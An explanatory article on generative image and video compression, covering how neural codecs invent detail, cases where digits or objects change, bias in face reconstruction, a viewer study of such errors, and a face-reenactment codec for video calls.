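# Generative Compression and the Line Between Recorded and Synthesized Media

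## What is generative compression, and how does it differ from a deepfake?

Generative compression shrinks pictures, video and sound. The sender transmits a short description of a recording, and a trained neural network at the receiving end rebuilds the recording from it, supplying the detail that the description left out. A deepfake is a picture, video or voice recording in which a neural network makes a person appear to do or say something they never did or said. Both use the same families of networks. They differ mostly in what went into the network, for what purpose, and with whose agreement, rather than in the output itself.

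### A photograph through JPEG

A phone photograph of a crowd on a city square might have twelve million pixels. With eight bits for each of three colour values, it takes up 24 bits per pixel, or 36 megabytes. A codec (a paired encoder and decoder) shrinks the file for storage or sending and then rebuilds the picture. Lossless codecs return every pixel exactly but save only about half the space on photographs, so phones and websites mostly use lossy codecs, which give up some accuracy for a much smaller file. The vast majority of images still use JPEG, a 1992 standard, and in *Artifact Filtering versus Artifact-Compensated Training in JPEG to JPEG AI Recompression*, Podtsepko, Kim and colleagues (2026) attribute this to its simplicity and low computing requirements.

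The JPEG encoder first cuts the picture into blocks of eight by eight pixels and rewrites each block as a mixture of 64 fixed wave patterns, ranging from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. This transform saves no space by itself, because it replaces 64 pixel values with 64 pattern weights, but in most blocks a few coarse patterns now carry nearly all of the picture. The encoder then quantizes the weights, dividing each by a step size from a table and rounding the result to the nearest whole number. The steps are larger for most of the fine patterns, to which the eye is less sensitive. Finally, the encoder packs the whole numbers without further loss, using short codes for common values and almost no space for long runs of zeros. The decoder unpacks the numbers, multiplies each by its step size and adds the wave patterns back together.

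In one block from a real photograph, the 64 brightness values take 512 bits. After the transform, the first number is 235.6. The encoder divides it by the step size, 16, and stores the rounded result, 15, which the decoder multiplies by 16 to get 240. Of the other 63 numbers, 58 round to zero. The encoder needs 31 bits for the whole block, and a corner pixel that had the value 139 comes back as 144, a difference nobody would see.

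Larger steps make smaller files and cruder pictures. Because the encoder rounds every block separately, neighbouring blocks stop matching at their borders and a grid of squares shows through. Where all the fine patterns have been rounded to zero, texture blurs. A sharp edge needs many fine patterns in the right proportions, and when some are missing, faint ripples called ringing appear beside it. At a very low quality setting, the distant faces on the square would be smears inside a visible grid. These flaws are ugly, but Hofer and Böhme (2026) point out in *When the Codec Hallucinates* that they let viewers judge how reliable an image is.

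### The same photograph through a neural codec

A neural codec keeps the stages and replaces the hand-made parts with trained networks. Lu, Shi and Ma (2026), in *End-to-End Learned Image Coding*, describe the common design. An encoder network turns the photograph into a compact grid of numbers, the latent representation, whose meaning no engineer chose. The encoder rounds these numbers, and a learned probability model estimates how likely each value is, so that the packing stage can give the likeliest values the shortest codes. A decoder network turns the rounded grid back into a picture. Engineers train all the parts together to make one quantity as small as possible:

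L = R + λD

Here R is the expected number of bits and D is the distortion, which measures how much the rebuilt picture differs from the original. The factor λ sets the weight of distortion relative to bits, so a larger λ gives a closer match but uses more bits. The usual choice for D is mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between original and rebuilt pixel values.

The most important change for authenticity is in what the receiver has before any file arrives. A JPEG decoder has 64 wave patterns that aren't tailored to any subject, whereas a neural codec has weights, which are numbers that training has fitted to a large collection of photographs. The codecs that Lu and colleagues tabulate have between 7 million and 117 million weights. JPEG AI, the neural standard from the committee behind JPEG, specifies the decoder, including its weights, but leaves the encoder open,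 as *Subjective Visual Quality Assessment for High-Fidelity Learning-Based Image Compression* (2025) explains. According to *Three Forensic Cues for JPEG AI Images* (2025), the standard has three versions of the decoder, and the more complex ones can produce better pictures. Two devices that both follow the standard can therefore produce different pictures from the same file.

### Fidelity and realism

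None of this makes a codec generative. The developers of JPEG AI trained it for fidelity to the input picture. Training begins with mean squared error as the measure of distortion and later adds MS-SSIM, a score that compares image structure at several scales. When Podtsepko and colleagues fed ordinary JPEG files to a JPEG AI codec trained on uncompressed images, the output kept the JPEG damage because the codec treated it as part of the picture. They then retrained the codec with JPEG-damaged pictures as input while still scoring the output against the undamaged originals. The retrained codec removed much of the damage, produced files 10.9 to 12.9 per cent smaller, and ran no slower. Without any generative training, it learned to estimate an undamaged picture that its encoder never received.

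When bits are scarce, reducing pixel error can make an image look less realistic. Suppose a compressed image has too few bits to record whether each pixel in a patch of grass is dark (0) or light (100), and the two are equally likely. A decoder trained to minimize squared error does best to output 50 for every pixel. Each pixel is then wrong by 50, the average squared error is 2,500, and the patch turns an even grey. In *Lossy Compression, Realism, and Coordination*, Hamdi and Gündüz (2026) trace the blur of low-rate JPEG to the same source, because the reconstruction with the least squared error varies less than the original and loses its fine detail first. If the decoder instead picks dark or light at random, the patch has the contrast of real grass, but half of the pixels are wrong by 100 and the average squared error rises to 5,000.

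The doubling holds beyond this example. According to Yang and Mandt (2026), in *Advances in Diffusion-Based Generative Compression*, a decoder whose output is statistically indistinguishable from real pictures has exactly twice the smallest squared error achievable at that file size, unless the sender and receiver also share a source of random numbers.

Realism, in this technical sense, means that the rebuilt pictures as a group follow the same statistics as real ones, whether or not each picture matches its original. Hamdi and Gündüz show that if closeness to the original does not matter, a decoder can reach perfect realism without receiving any bits, by picking a good picture at random from a fixed collection. The viewer would see a flawless photograph unrelated to the square.

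A generative decoder is trained to output realistic detail, including detail that nobody transmitted. Yang and Mandt use "generative compression" for methods that achieve perfect or near-perfect realism, and find that most of these methods first send a compact description and then generate the picture from it. The generator is usually a generative adversarial network (GAN) or a diffusion model. In a GAN, a second network learns to tell the decoder's output from real photographs, and training continues until it can hardly do so. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many small steps, guided by the transmitted description. Some neural codecs replace only their final stage with one of these networks.

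The output looks clean because training for realism penalizes features that real photographs seldom contain, such as grids, smears and ripples. The information discarded in compression is still missing, however. For a Paris scene with a crowd on a flight of steps, Hofer and Böhme used 1.25 bits per pixel with JPEG and 0.17 with HiFiC, a codec with a GAN decoder. At those rates, the twelve-megapixel photograph would take about 1.9 megabytes with JPEG and about 255 kilobytes with HiFiC. The decoder has to fill in the missing detail, and sometimes this changes what the picture means, as when an engraved 8 becomes a 6. Researchers call this a miscompression.

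The balance between closeness to the original and realism can be chosen after the sender has made the file. *Adaptive Fused Prior Transfer for Controllable Generative Image Compression* (2026) describes Multi-Realism, a codec with a decoder control that sets how realistic the output should be. The same compressed file can therefore produce a blurry picture or a crisp one with synthesized texture, and nothing in the file identifies either as "the" photograph.

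### Upscaling, reenactment and deepfakes

Super-resolution, or upscaling, produces a picture with more pixels than the input by estimating the missing detail. For the network, this is nearly the same task as generative decoding. HFD, a method that Yang and Mandt review, first decodes an ordinary blurry picture and then refines it with a diffusion model, much as a restoration tool repairs a damaged JPEG. The main difference is that a codec's designers also choose how the picture is damaged. *Survey on Visual Signal Coding and Processing with Generative Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports that GANs and diffusion models are used in compression, restoration and editing.

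Reenactment animates a picture of a face with movements taken from another source. The same network could be used to make a deepfake or to compress a video call. If the movements come from another person, the result is a classic deepfake. In a video call, the movements come from the person in the picture, and reenactment works as a codec because sending the picture and a little motion data takes far less bandwidth than sending full video.

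| Use | What goes in | What the network supplies | Usual purpose | Whose consent matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative decoding | A compact description of one recording | Texture and small detail | A smaller file | The sender's, who may not know which codec a service uses |
| Super-resolution | A small or blurred picture | Detail between the recorded pixels | A larger or sharper picture | The picture owner's |
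| Reenactment in a call | The caller's face and the caller's own movements | Most of the frames | A call over a weak connection | The caller's |
| Deepfake | A person's likeness or voice, with words or movements from another source | The event itself | Showing what did not happen | The depicted person's, often missing |

A finished file does not reveal purpose or consent. If an actor licenses a synthetic double, the pixels are the same as if the actor had refused. The input may be a better way to distinguish generative compression from a deepfake, since a compressed recording derives from something a camera saw, but the difference is one of degree. The transmitted description can be as little as a text caption, as in Text+Sketch, another method in the review by Yang and Mandt, which gives the caption to an existing text-to-image model. A caption alone did not preserve the layout of the scene,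 so the designers added a sketch of its edges for larger files. With the caption alone, decoding a photograph and generating an illustration are the same operation, and they differ only in where the caption came from.

Definitions of authenticity do not quite cover this case. Hofer and Böhme follow a common one, under which an image is not authentic if someone has edited the original to alter its meaning or if AI has generated it entirely. A generatively decoded photograph of the square meets neither condition, since it began with a real exposure and nobody edited it, but it may show fewer people than stood there.

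### Detectors and signatures

Someone who doubts a recording can examine the recording itself or look for a record of where it came from.

A deepfake detector is a classifier, a network that engineers train on genuine and fake media to score how likely a new file is to be synthetic or manipulated. Someone must then choose a threshold, the score above which a file is labelled fake. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine recordings by mistake, and these errors are called false positives. At a false positive rate of one per cent, a platform that screens a million genuine photographs wrongly flags ten thousand of them. Many detectors depend on traces that generating networks leave in their output. A generative decoder is also a generating network, and Hofer and Böhme cite earlier work in which neural compression misled deepfake detectors.

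A provenance signature does the second, without judging how the picture looks. A camera, an editing program or a publisher attaches a record of how the file was made and signs it with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the secret key signed the record and that nobody has altered the signed material since. The best-known scheme is Content Credentials, which follows the C2PA technical standard. A valid signature shows who vouches for the record, but not that the record is true. Most genuine recordings carry no signature, so its absence proves little. The record is also closely tied to the file, in the strictest case to its exact bytes, which every codec changes.

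People could use both tools with some confidence when delivery only degraded a recording. Losses were either visible or small enough to ignore, and synthesized content was there because someone had chosen to synthesize it. When a generative decoder reconstructs the photograph of the square, the photograph still has a genuine origin, because light from that crowd reached a sensor. But a particular face on the steps may come more from the decoder's training pictures than from that light, and the viewer cannot tell which faces do. Hofer and Böhme quote the designers of one adjustable codec, who conceded that it is unclear which details come from the original and which the system added. This leaves open what "genuine" can mean for a recording when its delivery synthesizes some of the pixels.

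## Why does a generative decoder invent detail, and do viewers notice?

A generative decoder has to output a complete, sharp picture from a file that doesn't specify much of the detail. An uncompressed colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, takes up about 786 kilobytes. At 0.17 bits per pixel, the rate HiFiC used for the Paris crowd, the compressed file is about 5.6 kilobytes, so the decoder outputs about 141 bits for every bit it receives.

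### What the file can settle

Much of the reduction in file size is harmless because nearly every possible arrangement of 262,144 coloured pixels looks like static, and a codec fitted to photographs needs no codes for static. This lets 5.6 kilobytes hold a recognisable view of Paris. But many different crowds on the same steps would compress to the same file, and neither the decoder nor the viewer can determine from that file which crowd was there.

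Blau and Michaeli (2019), in *Rethinking Lossy Compression*, apply a standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, to codecs. Write X for the original picture, B for the compressed file and Y for the decoded picture. Then

I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; B)

Here I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A file cannot carry more information about the scene than its length in bits, so the decoded picture carries at most 44,600 bits about Paris, whether the decoder blurs, sharpens or adds random texture.

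The decoder also holds much information beyond the bits it receives. HiFiC has 180 million weights (Hofer and Böhme, 2024, *A Taxonomy of Miscompressions*). But those weights are the same for every picture, so they contain information about photographs in general, not about the particular one being decoded. In effect, they supply a statistical expectation of what usually goes with the bits received.

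Detail that a decoder fills in from expectation can be correct. Given the rough outline of a brick wall, a decoder will usually be right to put mortar between the bricks, because brick walls are alike. It will be wrong where a scene is unusual, and the unusual parts are often what make a photograph valuable as a record.

### An 8 that may be a 6

Suppose a photograph includes an engraved serial number, and the bits for one digit leave a 60 per cent chance that it is an 8 and a 40 per cent chance that it is a 6. The two digits differ mostly in the short stroke at the upper right that closes the top loop of the 8. A pixel on that stroke has the value 100 if the digit is an 8 and 0 if it is a 6.

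A decoder that minimizes squared error outputs the weighted average, 60. The pixel is off by 40 if the original was an 8 and by 60 if it was a 6, so the average squared error is 0.6 × 40² + 0.4 × 60² = 2,400. The reader sees a half-strength stroke and can tell that the digit is uncertain.

An ideal generative decoder picks one of the two digits at random, with the probabilities that the file supports, so it outputs a crisp 8 six times in ten and a crisp 6 four times in ten. An 8 comes out as a 6 in 0.6 × 0.4 = 24 per cent of all cases, and a 6 comes out as an 8 in another 24 per cent, so the digit is wrong 48 per cent of the time. Each error puts the pixel off by 100, so the average squared error is 0.48 × 100² = 4,800, twice that of the blur.

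Always choosing the likelier digit would get 40 per cent of the doubtful digits wrong, compared with 48 per cent for drawing at random in proportion to the odds. But it would turn every doubtful 6 into an 8, so a large collection of decoded serial numbers would contain too few 6s. Blau and Michaeli's 2019 paper derives an exact formula for a source that takes only two values, and the formula gives the same two error rates. Without further bits, no decoder can get fewer than 40 per cent wrong, and a decoder that must keep the two values in their true proportions can't get fewer than 48 per cent wrong.

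### Why the squared error doubles

A short derivation shows why the same doubling appears for whole pictures and any probabilities. Let M be the average of all the originals that could have produced the file B, weighted by how likely each one is. M is the best average guess, the picture with the smallest expected squared error, and D is that error. Now let the decoder output a picture Y that it draws at random from the same weighted collection of originals. Its expected squared error is

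E‖X − Y‖² = E‖X − M‖² + E‖Y − M‖² − 2E[(X − M)·(Y − M)]

where E stands for the average over all pictures and ‖ ‖² adds up the squared differences over all pixels. The term E‖X − M‖² is D by definition. The term E‖Y − M‖² is also D, because for a given file X and Y come from the same collection with the same probabilities, so Y lies as far from M on average as X does. The product term is zero. For a given file X and Y are independent, which means that the average of the product equals the product of the averages, and both X − M and Y − M average to zero. What remains is 2D.

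A decoder of this kind also has perfect realism, meaning that its output over all files has the same statistics as the originals. It replaces each original with one that could have produced the same file, choosing each candidate as often as it occurs among the originals that compress to that file. Blau and Michaeli proved this for restoring damaged pictures in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017) and extended it to compression two years later.

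### Rate, distortion and realism

Blau and Michaeli tie realism to an experiment that anyone could run. An examiner receives pictures one at a time, half of them real and half from an algorithm, and has to say which are which. The best possible examiner is right with probability

½ + ½d

where d measures how far the statistics of the two groups differ, on a scale from 0 to 1. At d = 0 the examiner does no better than a coin toss.

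The 2019 paper sets realism against the two older quantities. Blau and Michaeli define R(D, P) as the lowest rate at which a codec can keep the average distortion at or below D and the statistical difference between its output and real pictures at or below P. With P = ∞ there is no realism requirement, and the function reduces to the rate-distortion function that Claude Shannon introduced in 1959. With P = 0 realism must be perfect. They prove that under mild conditions the two curves differ, so that at some levels of distortion perfect realism costs more bits. For squared error there is a ceiling on the extra cost:

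R(D, 0) ≤ R(D/2, ∞)

In terms of file size, this doubling means that achieving perfect realism with error D never takes more bits than achieving error D/2 with no realism requirement.

The proofs cover nearly every measure of distortion, so replacing squared error, a crude measure of likeness, with a better one is unlikely to remove the conflict. Blau and Michaeli also checked this by experiment. They trained 98 small codecs on handwritten digits, using squared error and varying the emphasis on realism, then repeated the experiment with a measure that compares pictures by the features a digit-recognizing network extracts from them. The trade-off became somewhat weaker but did not go away.

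The digit experiment also illustrates the theory at very low rates. Two bits per digit allow only four possible files for ten digits. Codecs trained only for low error kept returning the same four poor pictures. Codecs trained for realism returned clean digits that all differed because the decoder added random variation, but most were not the digit that had been encoded.

Real systems may do worse or better than the theoretical limit. In the 2017 paper, Blau and Michaeli compared 16 programs that enlarge pictures fourfold, scoring each one for error and for realism. None did very well on both. The programs with the best realism scores had a root-mean-square error nearly √2 times that of the most accurate programs. That is nearly double the squared error, in line with the theorem's limit.

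The theorem sets an upper limit on the extra error, so drawing at random isn't always the most accurate way to be realistic. Chen and Khisti (2026), in *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory*, explain that the extra error depends on how strictly one defines realism. Under the strict definition, a long sequence of decoded values must have the right statistics as a whole, and the squared error exactly doubles, as Yang and Mandt report. Under a looser definition, each value only has to have the right statistics on its own, and the increase is often smaller. For values that follow a bell curve, Chen and Khisti's formula for the looser definition gives an increase of 7 per cent at one bit per value and 47 per cent at a tenth of a bit, approaching 100 per cent only as the rate falls to zero. With enough bits, the conflict between accuracy and realism nearly vanishes, but generative codecs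 attract interest because they work with very few.

For the same bell-curve source, a single encoder can support the whole range from most accurate to most realistic output. The decoder only has to scale its output differently, which fits how adjustable codecs such as Multi-Realism behave.

Requiring realism also changes what a good encoder sends. When the only goal is to minimize error, the best encoder sends no bits for the faintest components of a signal, which in pictures are often the fine detail. Chen and Khisti report that when realism is also a goal, the best encoder gives every component at least some bits. So an ideal generative codec would keep some of the true texture where an error-minimizing codec would drop it all.

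In video, motion looks steadier if the decoder keeps each frame statistically consistent with all the frames before it, but an error in one frame then carries over into later ones, which Chen and Khisti call error permanence. If an 8 becomes a 6, for example, it is likely to stay a 6. Judging every frame separately gives the decoder more freedom to correct errors, but makes the video somewhat less consistent over time.

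### When invented detail changes the meaning

Most invented detail does no harm, since few people care about the exact position of a blade of grass. Hofer and Böhme count a reconstruction as a miscompression only if a person would describe the relevant part of the original and the decoded version differently in words. They compressed pictures from three standard test collections with five neural codecs and inspected the results for 552 pictures by eye, using difference images where necessary. All five codecs produced miscompressions. They then focused on HiFiC and on CDC, a codec with a diffusion decoder, because the output of these two looked the most deceptively authentic.

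They sort miscompressions by what happens to the signal.

| Type | What changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Amplitude | Brightness, colour strength or the intensity of fine detail | Brake lights go out; a lit watch display goes dark; the cross on a church tower vanishes; people disappear from a park |
| Geometry | Position, angle, size or outline | A French flag looks like graffiti on the wall behind it; a face in profile points another way; a leaf looks like a crack in the floor |
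| Shape | The contour of an object | An 8 on a camera lens becomes a 6; arrow-shaped traffic lights become round ones |

Many real cases combine types. Hofer and Böhme add a separate label, "symbol", for any miscompression that affects a sign with a fixed meaning, such as a letter, a traffic light, a wedding ring or a religious pendant. A tiny change to the signal can completely change what such a sign means. The round green light in the table, for instance, typically tells drivers they may go in any direction, whereas the arrow permitted only one.

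In the clearest case, HiFiC changed a printed number from 2264-7668 to 2254-7664, and both wrong digits were easy to read. Google's text-recognition software also read the altered number, so a machine check did not reveal the error. In a JPEG file of the same size, the number was hard to read.

Small details are the most at risk of being replaced by invented ones. Hofer and Böhme cite a bystander's phone photo that helped police identify a suspect in the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. The relevant part made up 0.2 per cent of the pixels, which would be 24,000 pixels in a twelve-megapixel photograph. At 0.17 bits per pixel, an encoder that spread its bits evenly would use about half a kilobyte for that part.

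Pictures of one large object against a plain background fared better. CDC tended to garble text visibly, which is safer than replacing it with legible but wrong text. Rerunning CDC with different random noise did not remove the miscompressions. Beyond these patterns, the errors seemed unpredictable. This work can't be used to estimate how often miscompressions occur, because the authors were searching for examples and used their own judgement of what counts as a change in meaning. They call the taxonomy provisional for that reason.

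HiFiC's developers listed small text and faces among the codec's failures and advised against using it for medical images or important documents.

This kind of substitution predates neural compression. In 2013 the German computer scientist David Kriesel found that two Xerox office machines, the WorkCentre 7535 and 7556, altered numbers in the documents they scanned. According to HuffPost UK's *Xerox Machines Randomly Changing Numbers On Documents Says Researcher David Kriesel*, they changed room dimensions on construction plans. *A New Source of Data Errors* (2014) describes a scan in which many 6s had turned into 8s and gives JBIG2 compression as the apparent cause. JBIG2 is a format for black-and-white pages. To save space, its encoder may store one copy of a small patch, such as a printed character, and reuse it wherever another patch looks similar enough. It can therefore replace a slightly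 smudged 6 with a clean 8.

The scanner and the generative decoder both replace an unclear mark with a clean one. The scanner copied the clean mark from elsewhere in the same scan, while the decoder generates it using weights trained on other people's photographs.

Kriesel had the originals to compare, but he still had to argue his case. His account, *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, stresses how long he gave the company before he went public. Xerox maintained that the fault affected only scans, and only after a user had changed both the compression and image quality settings. Rick Dastin, a Xerox vice president, said the factory defaults were safe. Slashdot's *Xerox Confirms To David Kriesel Number Mangling Occuring On Factory Settings* reports that Kriesel then reproduced the fault on those defaults. Page2Pixel's *When copiers aren’t copying as they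 should…* (2013) quotes a statement in which the company thanked him and promised a software patch.

### Whose faces the decoder expects

A generative decoder fills gaps with detail it has learned to expect from its training pictures, which don't represent everyone equally. In *Gone With the Bits*, Qiu, Nichani and colleagues (2025) tested nine neural codecs and variants on pictures of faces measuring 64 by 64 pixels. They first trained the codecs on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which more than 70 per cent of the faces are white. They also trained separate classifiers to recognize six features, including skin, eye and hair type, and recorded how often each classifier was still right after compression for African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces. They measured bias as the largest gap in accuracy between any two groups.

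The standard error measures barely showed the problem. Two of the three gave nearly identical results for all four groups, and the third was only slightly worse for African faces. But as the files shrank, the classifiers lost much of their accuracy on skin type for African faces, while their accuracy on skin type for the other groups stayed fairly stable. For Asian faces, they lost accuracy on eye type. All the codecs showed some version of this pattern, to different degrees. The diffusion codecs had the most bias on skin type and the GAN codec the least, and on eye type the order was reversed.

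A classifier can itself be biased, so Qiu and colleagues also asked people to label skin type. At about 0.02 bits per pixel, the annotators' ability to identify the original skin type of African faces fell by 32 per cent, and they tended to see the faces as lighter. The classifiers lost more accuracy than the people did, probably in part because of blur. When the researchers blurred uncompressed photographs, the classifier assigned a lighter skin type to more than 30 per cent of the African faces, while it misclassified at most 6 per cent of faces in the other groups.

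GaussianMix-Attn, the codec in the human test, was not trained for realism. Its blurry output approximates an average of the likely originals. That average depends on the training pictures as much as a random draw would, so this decoder isn't neutral either, but a wrong face looks less convincing when it is blurry.

Rebalancing the training data only partly helped. One collection with similar numbers of faces from each racial group reduced the bias at medium file sizes, but another did not and sometimes made it worse. Training on African faces alone did not remove the bias either. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the codec fitted the most common skin type within that group, at the expense of the darkest. When they trained only on people with the darkest skin type, the reconstructions came much closer to the originals, although the classifier still labelled 30 per cent of them as a much lighter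 type. A codec for each skin type would be hard to build, since few photographs are labelled by skin type.

### What viewers notice

Until 2026, discussion of the risks to viewers rested on a few researchers' opinions of their own examples. Hofer and Böhme then ran the first user study of miscompressions, with 115 participants in a laboratory. Participants imagined that they had posted a photo they had taken on social media, and that it had spread until someone else saw it on another platform. The screen showed the original and received versions side by side and stated that they were not identical. The researchers did not mention neural compression, and only about a third of the participants had heard of it.

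Participants first said whether they could see a difference. Those who could then answered three questions on a six-point scale from "certainly not" to "certainly": whether the differences could lead to misunderstandings, whether they came from intentional editing, and whether they came from uncontrolled distortion such as compression. Hofer and Böhme hypothesized that miscompressions would seem more likely to cause misunderstandings, more like editing and less like distortion than other versions of the same scene.

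The study used 19 scenes and 36 image pairs. The neural versions came from four codecs: HiFiC, CDC, a JPEG AI reference model and an older codec trained on squared error. Participants were split into four groups, and each person saw twelve pairs: six miscompressions, three JPEG files, two neurally compressed pictures whose meaning had survived, and one identical pair to check attention. Apart from a few pairs that everyone saw, different groups saw different versions of a scene, so no one judged the same scene twice. Participants reported a difference in 1,131 of the 1,380 viewings, and only those viewings were rated.

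The analysis was a linear regression with a separate baseline for each participant and each scene, because some people rate everything as risky and some scenes look alarming in any version. The regression estimates how many steps on the scale a type of compression moves the average answer.

| Question | Shift for a miscompression | Effect size (Cohen's d) | Shift for a JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the differences lead to misunderstandings? | +0.98 | 0.86 | −1.03 |
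| Did they come from intentional editing? | +0.99 | 0.78 | −1.11 |
| Did they come from uncontrolled distortion? | −0.71 | 0.64 | +0.79 |

All three hypotheses held, with a probability below 0.001 that chance alone would produce shifts this large. Based on Cohen's d, which divides a shift by the remaining spread in the ratings, Hofer and Böhme call the effect on misunderstandings large and the other two moderate. The results stayed the same when they left out participants who had found the questions unclear or already knew the project, and when they left out the six who had reported seeing a difference in the identical pair. Whether a picture was a miscompression explained about 11 per cent of the variation in the misunderstanding ratings, while differences between scenes and between people explained 35 per cent.

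The result on editing has the most awkward consequences, because people have learned from thirty years of JPEG what compression damage looks like, and a miscompression looks different. Someone who compares a received picture with the original and finds a ring or a person missing is likely to conclude that somebody removed it. Deepfake detectors might seem to confirm the accusation, since neural codecs can mislead them too. Among other remedies, Hofer and Böhme suggest labels and a button that shows the picture as the sender saw it.

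Several scenes did not fit the pattern. For the Paris crowd, participants rated the risk at 3.1 out of 6 on average for the miscompression and 2.1 for the JPEG. Both ratings were on the "unlikely" side, and the difference was not significant for that scene alone. Participants who missed the vanished people had spent less time looking. In another scene, JPEG AI erased a red wind sock, and participants rated the risk no higher than for a version that kept it. They may have noticed only the general blur, or not recognized the object. Almost no one was worried by window shades that had changed from open to closed, though Hofer and Böhme remark that someone inspecting for construction faults might have answered differently.

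Some harmless neural compression raised suspicion. In a picture of a tattoo, even the version that kept the design scored 4.1 for risk, compared with 5.0 for the version that turned a crescent moon into a full moon. A smoothed picture of a person wearing rings looked more edited than the version that was missing a ring and a pendant, perhaps because the smoothing resembled a beauty filter.

The sample limits how well the averages generalize. The participants were German-speaking computer science undergraduates with a median age of 21, and 80 of the 115 were men. Hofer and Böhme selected the scenes by hand to cover different kinds and degrees of miscompression, and they say a different selection would have made the effects much stronger or much weaker. They also did not record which difference a participant had noticed, so some ratings may refer to a change in colour rather than a missing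 object. Some crops were only 128 pixels wide but were shown at the same size as the others, and their visible pixels made participants more likely to attribute differences to distortion.

The study is weaker evidence of whether people would notice a miscompression in ordinary life. Participants spotted a difference in about 89 per cent of the pairs that differed, but they had the original next to the copy and knew that something had changed. Even so, 14 per cent missed the change in the Paris crowd and about a third missed the window shades. A person who receives a photo in a chat has neither the original nor the warning. In the earlier research on edited photographs that Hofer and Böhme review, people detected the editing with 40 to 60 per cent accuracy, and the detail a generative decoder invents is at least as smooth as a good edit.

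## How does a face-reenactment codec carry a video call?

A face-reenactment codec sends a full picture of the caller at the start of a call and then, for each frame, a few dozen numbers that describe how the head and face have moved. The receiver's software animates the picture to match. A neural network generates every frame after the opening picture, even when both callers are who they appear to be.

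Ordinary video codecs also avoid sending every frame in full. H.264, the 2003 standard behind much of today's online video, predicts each block of pixels by copying a similar block from another frame, then sends a correction for any differences. These corrections keep the picture close to what the camera recorded. If too few bits are available, the corrections become coarse and viewers see blocks and smears. A basic face-reenactment codec sends no corrections, so the network's errors stay in the picture.

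### From one portrait to a moving face

The best-known design comes from the chip maker NVIDIA, which presented it at a computer vision conference in 2021. *One-Shot Free-View Neural Talking-Head Synthesis for Video Conferencing* (Wang, Mallya and Liu, 2020) describes a system of six networks, trained together on videos of people talking, including a new collection of about 1,000 hours. Each training example used two frames from the same video, and the researchers trained the networks to rebuild one frame from the other and a description of the motion. As in other GANs, another network judged whether the result looked real.

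In a call, the sender first transmits a source picture of the caller. One network turns it into a three-dimensional block of features. The depth is estimated from the flat picture, and it lets later steps move the head as a solid object. Another network places 20 keypoints in this space, at the positions they would have if the caller faced straight ahead with a neutral expression. The researchers didn't label these points. Training only pushed them to spread out over the face and to move with it when the researchers shifted or bent the picture, so a keypoint need not match a named feature such as the corner of an eye.

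For each new frame, the sender's device estimates the rotation of the head, R, its position, t, and a small offset for every keypoint, δ, which captures the expression. The receiver then works out where each keypoint belongs:

x_new = R_new · x_neutral + t_new + δ_new

Suppose the tip of the nose has a keypoint half a unit in front of the centre of the head, at (0, 0, 0.5), where the last number is depth. If the caller turns her head 30 degrees, the keypoint moves to (0.25, 0, 0.43). A smile would then shift the keypoints around the mouth a little more.

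To draw the frame, the software has to find out, for every location p in it, which part of the source picture to fetch. Each keypoint offers its own answer:

p_source = R_source · R_new⁻¹ · (p − x_new) + x_source

The formula takes the offset from the keypoint to p in the new frame, rotates it back to the head's angle in the source picture, and adds it to the keypoint's position there. The result is reliable only near the keypoint, so for each p another network assigns weights to the 20 keypoints' results, and the software fetches features from the weighted average position.

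The same network estimates which areas the source picture doesn't show. Finally, the generator turns the rearranged features into a flat picture and fills those areas. If the caller's lips were closed in the source picture, the generator predicts the teeth that appear when she speaks.

### A view no camera saw

Pose, expression and face shape are separate quantities in the formula, so the receiver can change one without changing the others. To turn the head, the software multiplies R_new by a rotation the user chooses and repeats the remaining steps. This can make a caller who is looking at her screen rather than her camera appear to face the other person, and the sender transmits no extra data.

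Wang and colleagues also trained a version that predicted the final keypoints directly, without separating pose from expression. Its pictures were only slightly worse, but it gave users no way to turn the head. The separation therefore does little for picture quality and mainly serves to allow this control.

The new viewpoint has to stay within a large neighbourhood of the original one, hence the paper's term "local free-view". In a test of turning faces to the front, 94 per cent of the results stayed close enough to the original for a face-recognition network to count them as the same person, and 91 per cent came within 15 degrees of the intended angle. About 86 per cent met both conditions, against 57 and 51 per cent for two earlier methods. The face-recognition score measures whether the result looks like the same person, so it would barely change if the result lacked a scar on a cheek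 that the source picture hid. The generator has no information about such a scar.

### One second of a call

For each frame, the sender transmits three numbers for the rotation, three for the position and three for each of the 20 offsets, 66 in all. At two bytes each they take 132 bytes, which lossless compression reduces to 84 on average. Wang and colleagues also trained an adaptive version that drops keypoints a frame doesn't need. It sends an average of 11.5 keypoints per frame, in 53 bytes.

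At 30 frames per second and 84 bytes per frame, one second of video takes about 2,500 bytes, or 20 kilobits. The same second of uncompressed video, at 512 by 512 pixels, would take 23.6 million bytes. The 2,500 bytes encode 1,980 numbers, all of which describe motion.

| Part of the picture | Numbers sent in one second | What the receiver relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation and position of the head | 180 | An estimate from the caller's camera |
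| Expression | 1,800 | An estimate from the caller's camera |
| Skin, hair, clothes, background | 0 | The source picture |
| Areas the source picture hides, such as teeth or the far cheek | 0 | The generator's training |
| Changes of colour or light, such as a blush | 0 | The source picture, until the sender updates it |

The table shows why the codec does well on a talking head and badly on nearly everything else in a call. The output degrades when a hand or an object covers part of the face. If someone else sits down or an object enters the scene, the sender has to transmit a new source picture or a correction. Wang and colleagues designed a compact correction of about 13.4 kilobytes, as much data as the adaptive version uses for eight seconds of motion. The sender transmits it only when the current source picture no longer gives a good result, so software on the sender's side determines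 when the receiver sees the real scene again.

The reported tenfold saving over H.264 comes from a test with viewers. For each of 222 videos, Wang and colleagues showed three online workers the H.264 and adaptive-codec versions side by side and asked which had better visual quality. Preferences were about even when H.264 ran at a quality setting of 36, where it used 10.37 times the bandwidth of the adaptive version and 6.5 times that of the version with all 20 keypoints.

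On the scale the researchers used, higher numbers mean poorer pictures, and a common H.264 encoder defaults to 23, so the codec matched a visibly damaged H.264 picture. The workers judged which video looked better without seeing the original, so the test did not measure which one was closer to it. In a separate test, the system's pixels differed from the originals by an average of about 11 steps on a 255-step scale.

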